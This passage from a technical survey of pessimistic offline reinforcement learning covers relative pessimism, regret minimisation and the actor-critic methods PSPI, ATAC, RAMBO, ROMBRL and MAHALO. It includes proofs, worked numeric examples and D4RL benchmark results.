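$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\bigl[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ is the version space of models with threshold $\alpha$. With R as the reference, the lowest gains are −1.3 for A, 0.5 for B and −6.5 for C. The learner switches to B and earns 7.0 instead of 6.5.

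If the true model survives and the reference is one of the candidate policies, the chosen policy is never worse than the reference:

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) &\geq \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\bigl[J_M(\hat\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\bigr] \\
&\geq \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\bigl[J_M(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - J_M(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\bigr] = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first inequality holds because the true model is one of the models over which the minimum is taken. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes the minimum gain, and the reference has a gain of zero in every model. The argument holds even if the log does not cover the reference.

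The learner could satisfy this guarantee by always returning the reference policy, but by using this criterion it also finds improvements that the data support. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are adults and half are children, and the reference policy gives everyone treatment Y. The log covers only adults, for whom treatment X is worth 6 and Y is worth 4. For children, either treatment could be worth anything from 0 to 10.

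Giving X to adults and Y to children gains $\tfrac12(6-4) = 1$ in every model, because the unknown value of Y for children cancels. Giving X to children as well could turn this gain into a loss of 4. Relative pessimism therefore changes the treatment only for adults. Absolute pessimism gives both policies a lower bound of 3, so it ranks them equally.

The cancellation works because the same model evaluates both policies. If each policy had its own set of value functions, the worst case for B relative to R would subtract R's highest value, 6.5, from B's lowest, 4.5. The result would be a loss of 2.0, so the learner would keep R even though B is better in all three models.

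### When the log does not cover the reference

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate their method, ARMOR, with the row of five cells described earlier, where the log contains only moves to the left. The reference policy always goes right. If we ignore discounting and count each reward once, going left is worth 0.1 in every model consistent with the log, while going right is worth 1.0 in some of them and 0 in others.

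Under absolute pessimism, the learner goes left because the lower bound is 0.1 rather than 0. Under relative pessimism, going left falls 0.9 short of the reference in the model where going right earns 1.0. Only a policy that copies the reference on the right-hand side avoids a possible loss relative to it, so the learner goes right and earns 1.0.

If the rightmost cell were worthless, the learner would make the same choice and earn 0 instead of 0.1. It would still do no worse than the reference, as guaranteed. The log contains no evidence that going right is a good idea, so the learner's success in this example depends on the choice of reference.

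Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a finite-data version of the improvement guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference for every threshold $\alpha \geq c\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant. A user can therefore try several thresholds above this minimum without expecting any of them to produce a policy worse than the reference. A very high threshold may make the learner keep the reference, because every change will perform worse than the reference under some surviving model.

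A separate theorem compares the learned policy with any other comparator $\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}$. It requires a threshold of the right size, $\alpha = c\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$, and bounds the loss $J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi)$ by a quantity of order

$$\Bigl(\sqrt{C_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})} + \sqrt{C_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\Bigr)\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

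The coefficient $C_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all models in the class, of a model's average squared error on the state-action pairs the policy visits to its average squared error on the data. It is never larger than the usual concentrability coefficient.

The reference appears in this bound because the learner has to estimate a difference. By the same argument as for absolute pessimism, the loss is at most the amount by which the learner underrates the comparator's gain over the reference:

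$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \leq \bigl[J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\bigr] - \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\bigl[J_M(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - J_M(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\bigr].$$

With B as the comparator and the well-covered policy A as the reference, B's true gain is 1.8 and its lowest gain is −0.3, so the loss is at most 2.1, slightly better than the 2.5 from absolute pessimism. With C as the reference, B's true gain is 7.0 and its lowest gain is −3.0, so the bound is 10.0. Neither A nor B beats C in every model, so the learner keeps C and earns nothing.

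If the reference is the behaviour policy, its coefficient is 1, and the result is almost the same as Uehara and Sun's guarantee for absolute pessimism. If the data don't cover the reference policy, the learned policy is still guaranteed to do no worse than it, but the guarantee relative to other policies may be useless.

Both guarantees weaken if the class contains only approximations to the true model. The improvement guarantee also depends on the search for the worst model. If a program comparing policies with R finds only M1, it calculates a gain of 3.5 for C and switches to C, which loses 6.5 under the true model. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails when the search is too weak.

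### The largest regret

Regret is the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the chosen policy earns. If $\pi_M$ is the best policy in model $M$, a learner that minimises worst-case regret solves

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\bigl[J_M(\pi_M) - J_M(\pi)\bigr].$$

If the learner knew the true model, the best policy's value would be a constant, so minimising regret would be the same as maximising value. When the model is uncertain, the best policy's value can vary from model to model. In the example, subtracting each policy's value from the best value in the same model gives the following regrets.

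| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| M2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| M3 (the truth) | 1.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Largest regret | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

The learner picks B, whereas absolute pessimism picks A and relative pessimism with C as the reference picks C. Under M3, B earns 7.0, A earns 5.2 and C earns 0.0. This order depends on which model is true, since A would earn the most under M2 and C would earn the most under M1.

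Randomising can reduce worst-case regret even when it lowers the guaranteed value. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a two-armed bandit. For example, if the first arm's mean reward lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second's between 0.3 and 0.7, absolute pessimism picks the first arm. Either arm alone has a worst-case regret of 0.3. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them halves this to 0.15 but lowers the guaranteed value from 0.4 to 0.35.

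Minimising regret can also favour options that the log barely covers. In the earlier case, another surviving model gives C a value of 500 and matches M1's values for A and B. Absolute pessimism still picks A. But the regret from passing up C could be 494 or more, while the regret from choosing it could be at most 7.0, so the regret criterion picks C. A user who wants to minimise regret therefore needs a class that excludes implausibly high values as well as implausibly low ones.

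### Choosing a reference and a criterion

Worst-case regret compares a policy with the best policy in each model, which, as Jiang and Xie point out, changes from model to model, while relative pessimism uses the same reference policy throughout. Bhardwaj and colleagues nevertheless describe both regret minimisation and absolute pessimism as special cases of their method. Regret minimisation is a special case in the sense that relative pessimism can return the regret-minimising policy unchanged if the user supplies it as the reference, but the user would first have to solve the regret problem to find that policy.

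The reason is that relative pessimism cannot guarantee a gain over a policy that is already optimal for some worst-case criterion of this kind. Suppose a policy $\pi'$ maximises

$$\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\bigl[J_M(\pi) + \psi(M)\bigr]$$

for some function $\psi$ that depends only on the model. If another policy were better than $\pi'$ in every surviving model, it would also have a higher minimum, which contradicts the choice of $\pi'$. Setting $\psi(M) = 0$ gives absolute pessimism, and setting $\psi(M) = -J_M(\pi_M)$ gives regret minimisation.

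A policy that is optimal in even one surviving model cannot be improved in this sense either, since no other policy does better in that model. A is the best policy under M2, B under M3 and C under M1, so relative pessimism returns whichever of the three it receives as the reference. R is not the best policy in any model, which is why the learner could improve on it. Running the method again with its own output as the reference brings no further guaranteed gain.

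Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the reference defines the learning goal and is more than a setting to tune. If an engineered driving rule or a diagnostic system is already in use and any deterioration would be unacceptable, it is the natural reference. A hospital that must achieve a minimum recovery rate needs a bound on the rate itself, so absolute pessimism suits it better. Regret suits a decision-maker who will be held accountable for missed opportunities and can accept a low value when every alternative would also have done badly.

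Pointwise bounds are useful when the user wants a guarantee for individual states, such as a patient already in a late stage of an illness. If all the penalties are large enough, $\hat V_h(s)$ is a lower bound on the learned policy's value from state $s$ onwards. A bound on $J(\pi)$ applies only to the average over starting states.

These distinctions also affect how to read the bandit result of Xiao and colleagues, in which pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules tie in the worst case. They measured the worst case by regret, but the pessimistic rule, which uses the lower end of each interval, is designed to guarantee a high reward. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that judging a method by a criterion it does not optimise can lead to unusual conclusions like this one. On that view, the tie matters to a user who cares about regret, but it is not evidence against pessimism for a user who needs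 a guaranteed value.

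## Algorithms and benchmark results

Finding the policy with the highest lower bound requires searching the whole policy class and, for each policy, finding the lowest value among the functions that pass the Bellman-error test. Even a small problem can have far too many policies to check one by one. Xie et al. and Uehara and Sun both acknowledge that their exact methods are computationally inefficient. Practical algorithms replace the Bellman-error threshold with a penalty and improve a single policy in small steps.

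### Replacing the threshold with a penalty

Instead of discarding functions whose score $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi)$ exceeds a threshold, the program solves

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\bigl\{J_f(\pi) + \lambda\,\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi)\bigr\}$$

for a fixed $\lambda > 0$. This looks like the Lagrangian method for constrained problems, but Jiang and Xie point out that a true Lagrangian method would also optimise $\lambda$. With a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty and the threshold can treat the same policies very differently.

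In the earlier example of four treatments with a threshold of 0.16, underrating a treatment by $e$ lowers its value by $e$ and adds $\lambda p e^2$ to the penalty, where $p$ is the treatment's share of the log. The sum of the value and the penalty is smallest at $e = 1/(2\lambda p)$, whereas the threshold allows an error of up to $\sqrt{0.16/p}$. With $\lambda = 1.56$, these two errors are equal for treatment A.

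| Treatment | Share of the log | True mean | Lowest value with the threshold | Value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 32% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| C | 4% | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| D | 0% | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is much harsher on C because the error grows as $1/p$ instead of $1/\sqrt{p}$. Raising $\lambda$ to 6.25 would bring C back to 5.0 but leave A a safety margin of only 0.125, a quarter of its margin under the threshold.

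### Pessimistic soft policy iteration

The practical algorithm of Xie and colleagues is called PSPI, for pessimistic soft policy iteration. It is an actor-critic method, which alternates between estimating values (the critic) and adjusting a policy to raise those estimates (the actor). It works as follows:

1. Start with a policy $\pi_1$ that gives every action the same probability.
2. In round $t$, find the critic $f_t$ that minimises the penalised objective for the current policy $\pi_t$.
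3. In every state, shift probability towards the actions that the critic rates highly: $\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s)\exp(\eta f_t(s,a))$.
4. After $T$ rounds, return a trajectory-level mixture, in which the agent picks one of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ at random and follows it throughout.

The step size is $\eta = \sqrt{\log|\mathcal{A}|/(2V_{\max}^2T)}$, which makes each change small. Suppose there are two actions, values range from 0 to 10, and every critic rates the first action 6 and the second 4. With 100 rounds, each update multiplies the odds of the first action by 1.012. The final policy chooses the first action 76% of the time. The mixture chooses it 64% of the time, so it earns 0.72 less than always taking the first action. With 10,000 rounds, this gap falls to 0.12.

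Larger steps would be faster here but risky when the critics change. Suppose one surviving function rates two actions 1 and 0, and another reverses the ratings. A learner that always switches to the action the latest critic rates highest earns nothing if the next critic rates that action 0 each time. Repeating either action would have averaged ½ against the same critics. With exponential weights, the average shortfall relative to any fixed choice shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, whatever critics appear.

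Jiang and Xie explain the guarantee by splitting the loss in each round into three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - J(\pi_t) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(&\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}}}\bigl[f_t(s,\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - f_t(s,\pi_t)\bigr] \\
&+ \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}}}\bigl[\mathcal{T}^{\pi_t}f_t - f_t\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_t}}\bigl[f_t - \mathcal{T}^{\pi_t}f_t\bigr]\Bigr).
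\end{aligned}
$$

The exponential weights make the first part small on average over the rounds. The second part is small if the log covers the comparator. The third part, divided by $1-\gamma$, equals the critic's value for $\pi_t$ minus the true value, so it cannot be positive if the critic gives a valid lower bound. PSPI needs Bellman completeness for every policy it might produce, whereas the exact method needs it only for the comparator.

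### What the approximation costs in data

The penalty also slows the rate at which the guarantee improves. Even the true function $Q^\pi$ gets a score of order $1/n$ by chance, so the penalised minimum can exceed $J(\pi)$ by about $\lambda/n$. The critic can have a score of up to about $V_{\max}/\lambda$, which corresponds to a Bellman error of order $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Raising $\lambda$ increases the first error and reduces the second. They balance when $\lambda$ grows as $n^{2/3}$, and both then shrink as $n^{-1/3}$.

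For general function classes, each round also makes the policy more complex. The policy after $T$ rounds depends on $T$ critics, so the number of possible policies grows exponentially with $T$ and the statistical error becomes $(T/n)^{1/3}$. Setting this equal to the optimisation error of $1/\sqrt{T}$ gives $T \propto n^{2/5}$ and a total loss of order $n^{-1/5}$.

| Method | Rate | Data needed to halve the bound |
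|---|---|---|
| Exact version-space method | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| PSPI, linear functions | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much |
| PSPI, general functions | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times as much |

These rates are upper bounds, and Xie and colleagues call their count of possible policies conservative. For linear functions, the count hardly depends on $T$ because a sum of linear critics is also linear.

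### Linear functions and posterior sampling

For linear functions, the critic's problem is the convex quadratic programme mentioned earlier, and if certain matrices are invertible, it has a closed-form solution. With unlimited data and a complete class, working out the minimum gives the critic's value for the policy as

$$J(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\lambda(1-\gamma)^2}\;\bar\phi_\pi^\top\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\,\bar\phi_\pi,$$

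provided that no limit on the weights or values interferes. The quadratic form is the measure of coverage from the linear case, so the program in effect subtracts a penalty for poor coverage.

Zanette and colleagues use convex programmes that keep the constraint instead of using a penalty, and their actor also updates the policy with exponential weights. Their error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so an efficient algorithm can avoid the slower rate in the linear case.

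Uehara and Sun's Bayesian method is based on posterior sampling, which draws models at random instead of searching for the worst case. Successive models agree where the offline data has good coverage but can disagree elsewhere, so a policy is less likely to keep exploiting the same error. The method requires updating the posterior and sampling from it, which is difficult for large neural networks.

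Nguyen-Tang and Arora, in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sample value functions instead of models and prove a worst-case guarantee, not just one that holds on average over the prior. They find that methods based on version spaces, penalties and posterior sampling need comparable amounts of data under standard assumptions. According to their analysis, using a penalty does not have to lead to the slower rates for PSPI.

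### ATAC and the behaviour policy

Cheng and colleagues designed ATAC, short for Adversarially Trained Actor Critic, to improve on the behaviour policy $\mu$ even when the user chooses the penalty weight badly. The critic compares the learned policy's actions with the logged ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\bigl[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\bigr].$$

The critic $f^\pi$, the follower in the Stackelberg game described earlier, minimises $\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi,f) + \beta\mathcal{E}_\mu(\pi,f)$, where $\mathcal{E}_\mu$ is the average squared Bellman error and $\beta \geq 0$. The actor maximises $\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi,f^\pi)$.

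The proof starts from a standard identity, the performance difference lemma, by which $\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi,Q^\pi) = (1-\gamma)(J(\pi)-J(\mu))$. If the class contains $Q^\pi$, which has no Bellman error, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi,f^\pi) &\leq \mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi,f^\pi) + \beta\mathcal{E}_\mu(\pi,f^\pi) \\
&\leq \mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi,Q^\pi) = (1-\gamma)\bigl(J(\pi)-J(\mu)\bigr).
\end{aligned}
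$$

The actor therefore maximises a lower bound on the gain over the behaviour policy $\mu$, and this bound is zero when $\pi = \mu$. So, as in the proof for relative pessimism, the chosen policy is at least as good as $\mu$ for every $\beta$ if $\mu$ is one of the candidates.

Suppose doctors give treatments X and Y equally often, with mean benefits of 6 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. With unlimited data, ATAC makes the following choices.

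| $\beta$ | Share of patients given X | Guaranteed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.95 | 1.0 |

At $\beta = 0$, the rewards don't affect the critic, which can rate any departure from the doctors' choices as harmful, so the best response is to copy them. Cheng and colleagues describe this copying, known as imitation learning, as the most pessimistic form of offline reinforcement learning. If the class contains a rich set of smooth functions, this case resembles training a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to tell real data from imitations and another learns to produce imitations that the first can't detect.

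With finite data, a very large $\beta$ is risky because the critic fits noise in the Bellman errors. The possible loss relative to the behaviour policy includes a term proportional to $\beta/n$, so the guarantee holds as long as $\beta$ grows more slowly than the dataset size $n$. A user can start with $\beta$ at zero and raise it until performance drops.

The neural version updates the actor and the critic by gradient steps, with a learning rate 1,000 times higher for the critic. The critic therefore stays close to the worst case for the current policy, as the theory requires. Limits on the critic's weights keep its estimates from growing without bound, and a minimum level of randomness keeps the actor from settling on one action too early.

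ATAC trains its critic on the average of two losses, which worked better than either alone. The first is a common loss that takes its targets from slowly updated copies of the critic. Used alone, it made training diverge on a test dataset. The second takes its targets from the current critic. Training with it was stable but produced poor policies, and it brings back the bias from squared Bellman errors.

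### Training a model against the policy

The opponent can also be a model of the environment. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, first fit a model to the log by maximum likelihood. They then alternate between improving the policy in that model and changing the model to make the policy do worse. If $\varphi$ denotes the model's parameters and $\kappa$ the weight on pessimism, the model minimises

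$$\kappa J_\varphi(\pi) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\log P_\varphi(s',r\mid s,a).$$

To lower the policy's value, the program simulates transitions and adjusts the model so that results better than the critic's estimate become less likely and worse ones more likely. The likelihood term limits these changes only where there is logged data, so the model becomes pessimistic elsewhere.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this alternation because each update treats the other side as fixed. Their method, ROMBRL, accounts for the way the worst-case model changes with the policy. If $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters and $\varphi^\star(\theta)$ the worst model for that policy, the chain rule gives

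$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \left(\frac{\partial\varphi^\star}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\varphi}.$$

RAMBO uses only the first term. ROMBRL estimates both terms and adjusts the penalty weight during training to keep the model within a set distance of the best fit. It approximates the second derivatives so that computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

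On one dataset, ROMBRL did much better than alternating updates, while adding the second term with a fixed penalty helped only slightly. The reason for the large gain is not obvious. The set of allowed models does not depend on the policy, so at an exact solution of the constrained problem, a small change in the policy affects the worst-case value only directly, and the second term is zero. Any benefit from this term must come from stages of training where the model has not yet reached the worst case.

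In the theory behind ROMBRL, which uses Gaussian models, the distance needed to keep the true model in the set grows with the share of distinct state-action pairs in the log. Nearly every pair is distinct in continuous control, so a longer log would hardly reduce this distance. Chen and colleagues also state that two lemmas in Uehara and Sun's analysis of the likelihood test are wrong. The short proof given earlier that the test is valid does not rely on them.

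### Where programs depart from the proofs

Jiang and Xie identify several gaps between the theory and its neural implementations. For example, ATAC still relies on temporal-difference updates, which fit each state's value to a target built from the next state's estimated value. In a problem with a fixed number of steps, such methods work backwards, freezing later values before fitting earlier ones.

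Suppose a common first step leads to a state whose value could be anything from 0 to 10. A search over whole functions can lower the values of the first step and the later state together to 0. A backward method might first fit a value of 8 to the later state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no immediate reward, the value of the first step must then stay near 7.2, however much weight the program puts on pessimism at the start.

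PSPI's policy update is also awkward to use with neural networks, because the program must store every earlier critic and add up their ratings for every action to calculate the action probabilities. This is impractical when a robot chooses from a continuous range of forces, so researchers usually train a separate policy network.

A separate network has to compromise between states. Suppose it must choose the same action in two states, and the critic rates left higher by 1 in the first state and right higher by 1 in the second. If the first state makes up 90% of the log, maximising the average rating over the log selects left. But a comparator that always goes right might spend 90% of its time in the second state. Averaged over the comparator's visits, left is rated 0.8 lower than right, even though neither state is more than nine times as common in those visits as in the log. Jiang and Xie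 describe efficient learning with separate policy classes as an open problem.

Uncertainty about transitions causes a different difficulty, because the exponential-weights argument requires the comparator to visit states with the same frequencies in every round. The argument bounds the average shortfall in each state, then averages these bounds over the comparator's visits. PSPI's proof meets the requirement by treating each critic as correct in an environment with the true transitions but altered rewards.

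When the opponent chooses a new transition model in each round, the comparator's state-visit frequencies also change. Suppose the policy chooses left or right with equal probability in some state, and two successive critics give left a value 1 higher than right, then 1 lower. Averaged over the two rounds, always going left has no advantage in that state. But if a comparator that goes left visits the state 100% of the time in the first model and only 10% of the time in the second, its average advantage weighted by these visits is $\frac12(0.5 - 0.05) = 0.225$. Jiang and Xie find that a direct extension of PSPI has a guarantee only when the models differ in their rewards alone.

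The guarantees for RAMBO and ROMBRL apply to exact solutions that their programs may not reach. ROMBRL's convergence result covers only local solutions and requires training to start close enough to one.

### Scores on D4RL

Most experiments use D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated control tasks that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The locomotion tasks involve three robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data come from that policy's training, and "medium-expert" data combine the medium data with data from an expert.

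The table shows published scores averaged over the three robots. CQL (conservative Q-learning), a widely used method, lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log. The PSPI scores are for a neural version that Cheng and colleagues built by removing ATAC's comparison with the behaviour policy.

| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 76.2 | 81.0 | 107.0 | 88.0 |
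| Neural PSPI | 73.7 | 79.7 | 63.7 | 72.4 |
| ARMOR | 82.1 | 77.7 | 103.0 | 87.6 |
| RAMBO | 85.8 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 83.7 |
| CQL | 66.5 | 77.4 | 102.3 | 82.1 |
| Behaviour policy | 48.9 | 18.9 | 70.5 | 46.1 |

ATAC and neural PSPI score similarly except on medium-expert data, where PSPI scores below the behaviour policy on two of the three robots and ATAC scores above it on all three. On one dataset, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. This supports the idea that comparing with the behaviour policy protects against a badly chosen penalty.

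Comparisons with other methods are less reliable. The CQL scores in the table come from Rigter and colleagues, who used the second version of the datasets. Cheng and colleagues copied their CQL scores from the original paper, and these average 67.2. The two CQL averages differ by 15 points, which is more than the gap between any two of ATAC, ARMOR, RAMBO and CQL in the table.

The published scores also depend on tests that a purely offline learner could not run. Cheng and colleagues selected ATAC's $\beta$ for each dataset by trying policies in the simulator, and Rigter and colleagues reported the best of three settings for RAMBO. When Rigter and colleagues chose the settings without the simulator, RAMBO's total over twelve datasets fell from 826 to 786. Scores also vary with when training stops. On Hopper's medium data, ATAC's final policy scored 85.6, but the best of nine saved policies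 scored 102.8.

RAMBO showed larger weaknesses on other tasks. In AntMaze, where a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, RAMBO averaged 11 over six datasets, while implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating values for actions that aren't in the data, averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may be too aggressive and make the robot run into walls.

ATAC did not match the behaviour policy on logs of people controlling a robotic hand, or on logs that mix such demonstrations with imitations. On the human data for opening a door, it scored 2.5 against the demonstrators' 28.6. None of the other methods tested beat the demonstrators. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depended on earlier events as well as on the current state. In that case, no policy in the class could reproduce their behaviour, and ATAC's guarantee would not apply.

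Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether ARMOR, their model-based form of relative pessimism, could preserve the performance of a reference policy that the offline data do not cover. They trained the reference on expert data and gave ARMOR 14 datasets from less skilled behaviour or human demonstrations. ARMOR learned a correction to the reference's actions. It performed no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and clearly better on five. However, "no worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, which can also happen when performance has dropped slightly.

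RAMBO scored higher than ARMOR on two HalfCheetah datasets, which Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to RAMBO's much larger computing budget.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues compare ROMBRL with earlier methods on the same nine locomotion datasets. They also test the trained policies after adding random noise to the robot's movements, with a standard deviation of 5% of each change in state.

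| Method | Score without noise | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |

Without noise, MOBILE, which learns a model and subtracts a penalty where its estimates are uncertain, performs best. ROMBRL scores about the same as EDAC, which uses an ensemble of value functions and no model. With noise, ROMBRL is clearly ahead. RAMBO, which like ROMBRL trains a model against the policy, loses a fifth of its score, so an adversarial model alone does not make a policy robust to noise.

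ROMBRL also had the lowest average tracking error in three simulated tasks of controlling plasma in a fusion reactor. Its error was 47, compared with 68 for CQL, 156 for MOBILE and 168 for RAMBO. Each task was run with three random seeds, and the simulator was itself a neural model trained on data from a real reactor. These experiments mainly test how well a method handles random disturbances, rather than actions missing from the log.

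### Does pessimism explain the scores?

RAMBO provides some direct evidence that pessimism helps. Without the adversarial updates, its average score on twelve locomotion datasets fell from 69 to 58. But on some of these datasets it scored highest with the pessimism weight set to zero.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline methods, including ATAC, learned good policies on many benchmark datasets even when every reward in the log was zero or had its sign reversed. Maximising the recorded rewards cannot explain this success.

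Li, Misra and colleagues attribute the high scores of learners trained on wrong rewards to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. Pessimism favors policies that stay in situations the logged data covers, whatever the rewards. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a policy that stays within long logged episodes keeps the robot upright, which also earns a high true score. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a learner trained on any reward function in a given class can find a policy that is nearly optimal under the true rewards. A high benchmark score may therefore reflect how the dataset was built as much as the learner's ability to find the best policy for its rewards.

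Recent Bayesian work suggests that high scores may not require pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes a policy that maximises average value over an ensemble of models and can use its history to adapt to whichever model fits best. On D4RL, this approach generally matched or beat leading conservative methods, even with simulated trajectories of several hundred steps. The ensemble still accounts for uncertainty, but the method gives no lower bound on the chosen policy's value, and a hospital or power plant might need one before trying the policy.

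## Logs that lack rewards or actions, and preference data

The methods so far need a log that records both the action and the reward at every step, but many real logs record only one of them. For example, a laboratory may have unscored recordings of one robot's movements and scored videos of a different robot whose motor commands cannot be used. A version space can combine such logs because a hypothesis only has to fit the data that each log contains.

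### Combining two incomplete logs

Li and colleagues assume a reward log of tuples $(s, r, s')$ and an action log of tuples $(s, a, s')$. They also assume the reward depends on the transition from $s$ to $s'$, so a learner can estimate it without seeing the action. Their method, MAHALO (Modality-agnostic Adversarial Hypothesis Adaptation for Learning from Observations), searches over pairs of functions. The first, $g(s,s')$, estimates the reward and must fit the reward log. The second, a critic $f(s,a)$, must nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the action log, with $g$ supplying the missing rewards.

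Suppose doctors gave treatments X and Y equally often. The action log shows that X cured 80% of patients and left the rest ill, while Y always left patients stable with side effects. In the reward log, a cure scores 10 and continued illness scores 0, but side effects have no score. If rewards range from 0 to 10, every pair of models consistent with both logs gives X a value of 8 and Y some value from 0 to 10. The lower bound is therefore 8 for X, which can't be derived from either log alone, and 0 for Y.

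MAHALO builds on ATAC, the actor-critic method that measures a policy against the behaviour policy $\mu$. For each policy $\pi$, it solves

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\Bigl\{\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi,f) + \beta\,B(f,g) + \alpha\,R(g)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_\mu$ is the critic's estimate of the gain over $\mu$, $B(f,g)$ is the average squared Bellman error for $\pi$ on the action log, and $R(g)$ is the average squared error of $g$ on the reward log. The actor then maximises $\mathcal{L}_\mu$.

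Because $g$ also appears in the Bellman error, it can vary to lower the policy's estimated value wherever the reward log has no data. A program that fitted $g$ once and froze it might happen to score side effects at 9, which would make the learner prefer Y to X.

### The guarantee and its two gaps

MAHALO's main theorem bounds the loss relative to any comparator. Take a distribution over states and actions that both logs cover well. With suitable weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the bound has two statistical errors, one for each log, which shrink as the cube root of that log's length. Halving both takes eight times as much data. The bound also has two off-support errors that more data of the same kind does not remove:

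- The dynamics term counts the comparator's visits outside the well-covered distribution, weighted by the critic's Bellman errors there.
- The reward term counts the places outside that distribution where the comparator and the behaviour policy differ in how often they visit, weighted by the error in the guessed reward.

The reward term includes the behaviour policy because MAHALO estimates how much a policy gains over it. In the example, let the true score for side effects be 3, so that X is worth 8, Y is worth 3 and the doctors' policy is worth 5.5. A policy that gives X to a share $x$ of patients gains $(x-\tfrac12)(8-g)$ over the doctors, where $g$ is the guessed score for side effects. Giving X more often than the doctors loses if $g$ is 10, and giving it less often loses if $g$ is 0, so the learner copies the doctors. It earns 2.5 less than it would by always giving X. The theorem's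 reward term allows for a loss of 3.5, because the doctors give Y to half the patients, always giving X means giving Y to none, and the worst-case score of 10 is 7 above the true score.

Li and colleagues also analyse a version with absolute pessimism, whose reward term counts only the comparator's own visits. This version would choose X here, but it lacks MAHALO's other guarantee, that for any fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy once both logs are long enough. They also found it more sensitive to its settings.

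### Imitation as a special case

In imitation learning, the learner sees an expert's behaviour but no rewards. Li and colleagues turn this into a problem with two logs by giving every transition in the expert's demonstrations the maximum reward. A reward function is consistent with the data if it gives those transitions the maximum reward, whatever it assigns elsewhere. In the worst case it assigns zero elsewhere, so the learner does best by keeping to the expert's transitions.

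The learner doesn't need the expert's actions if the action log shows how to produce similar transitions. If the action log consists of the expert's own demonstrations, the improvement guarantee implies that the learner nearly matches the expert on the artificial reward. That reward represents the expert's real goal only if the expert behaved well.

The training labels in such data are all identical, so a reward predictor that the program fits once can match them perfectly by giving the maximum reward everywhere, which provides no reason to follow the expert.

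### Results on simulated robots

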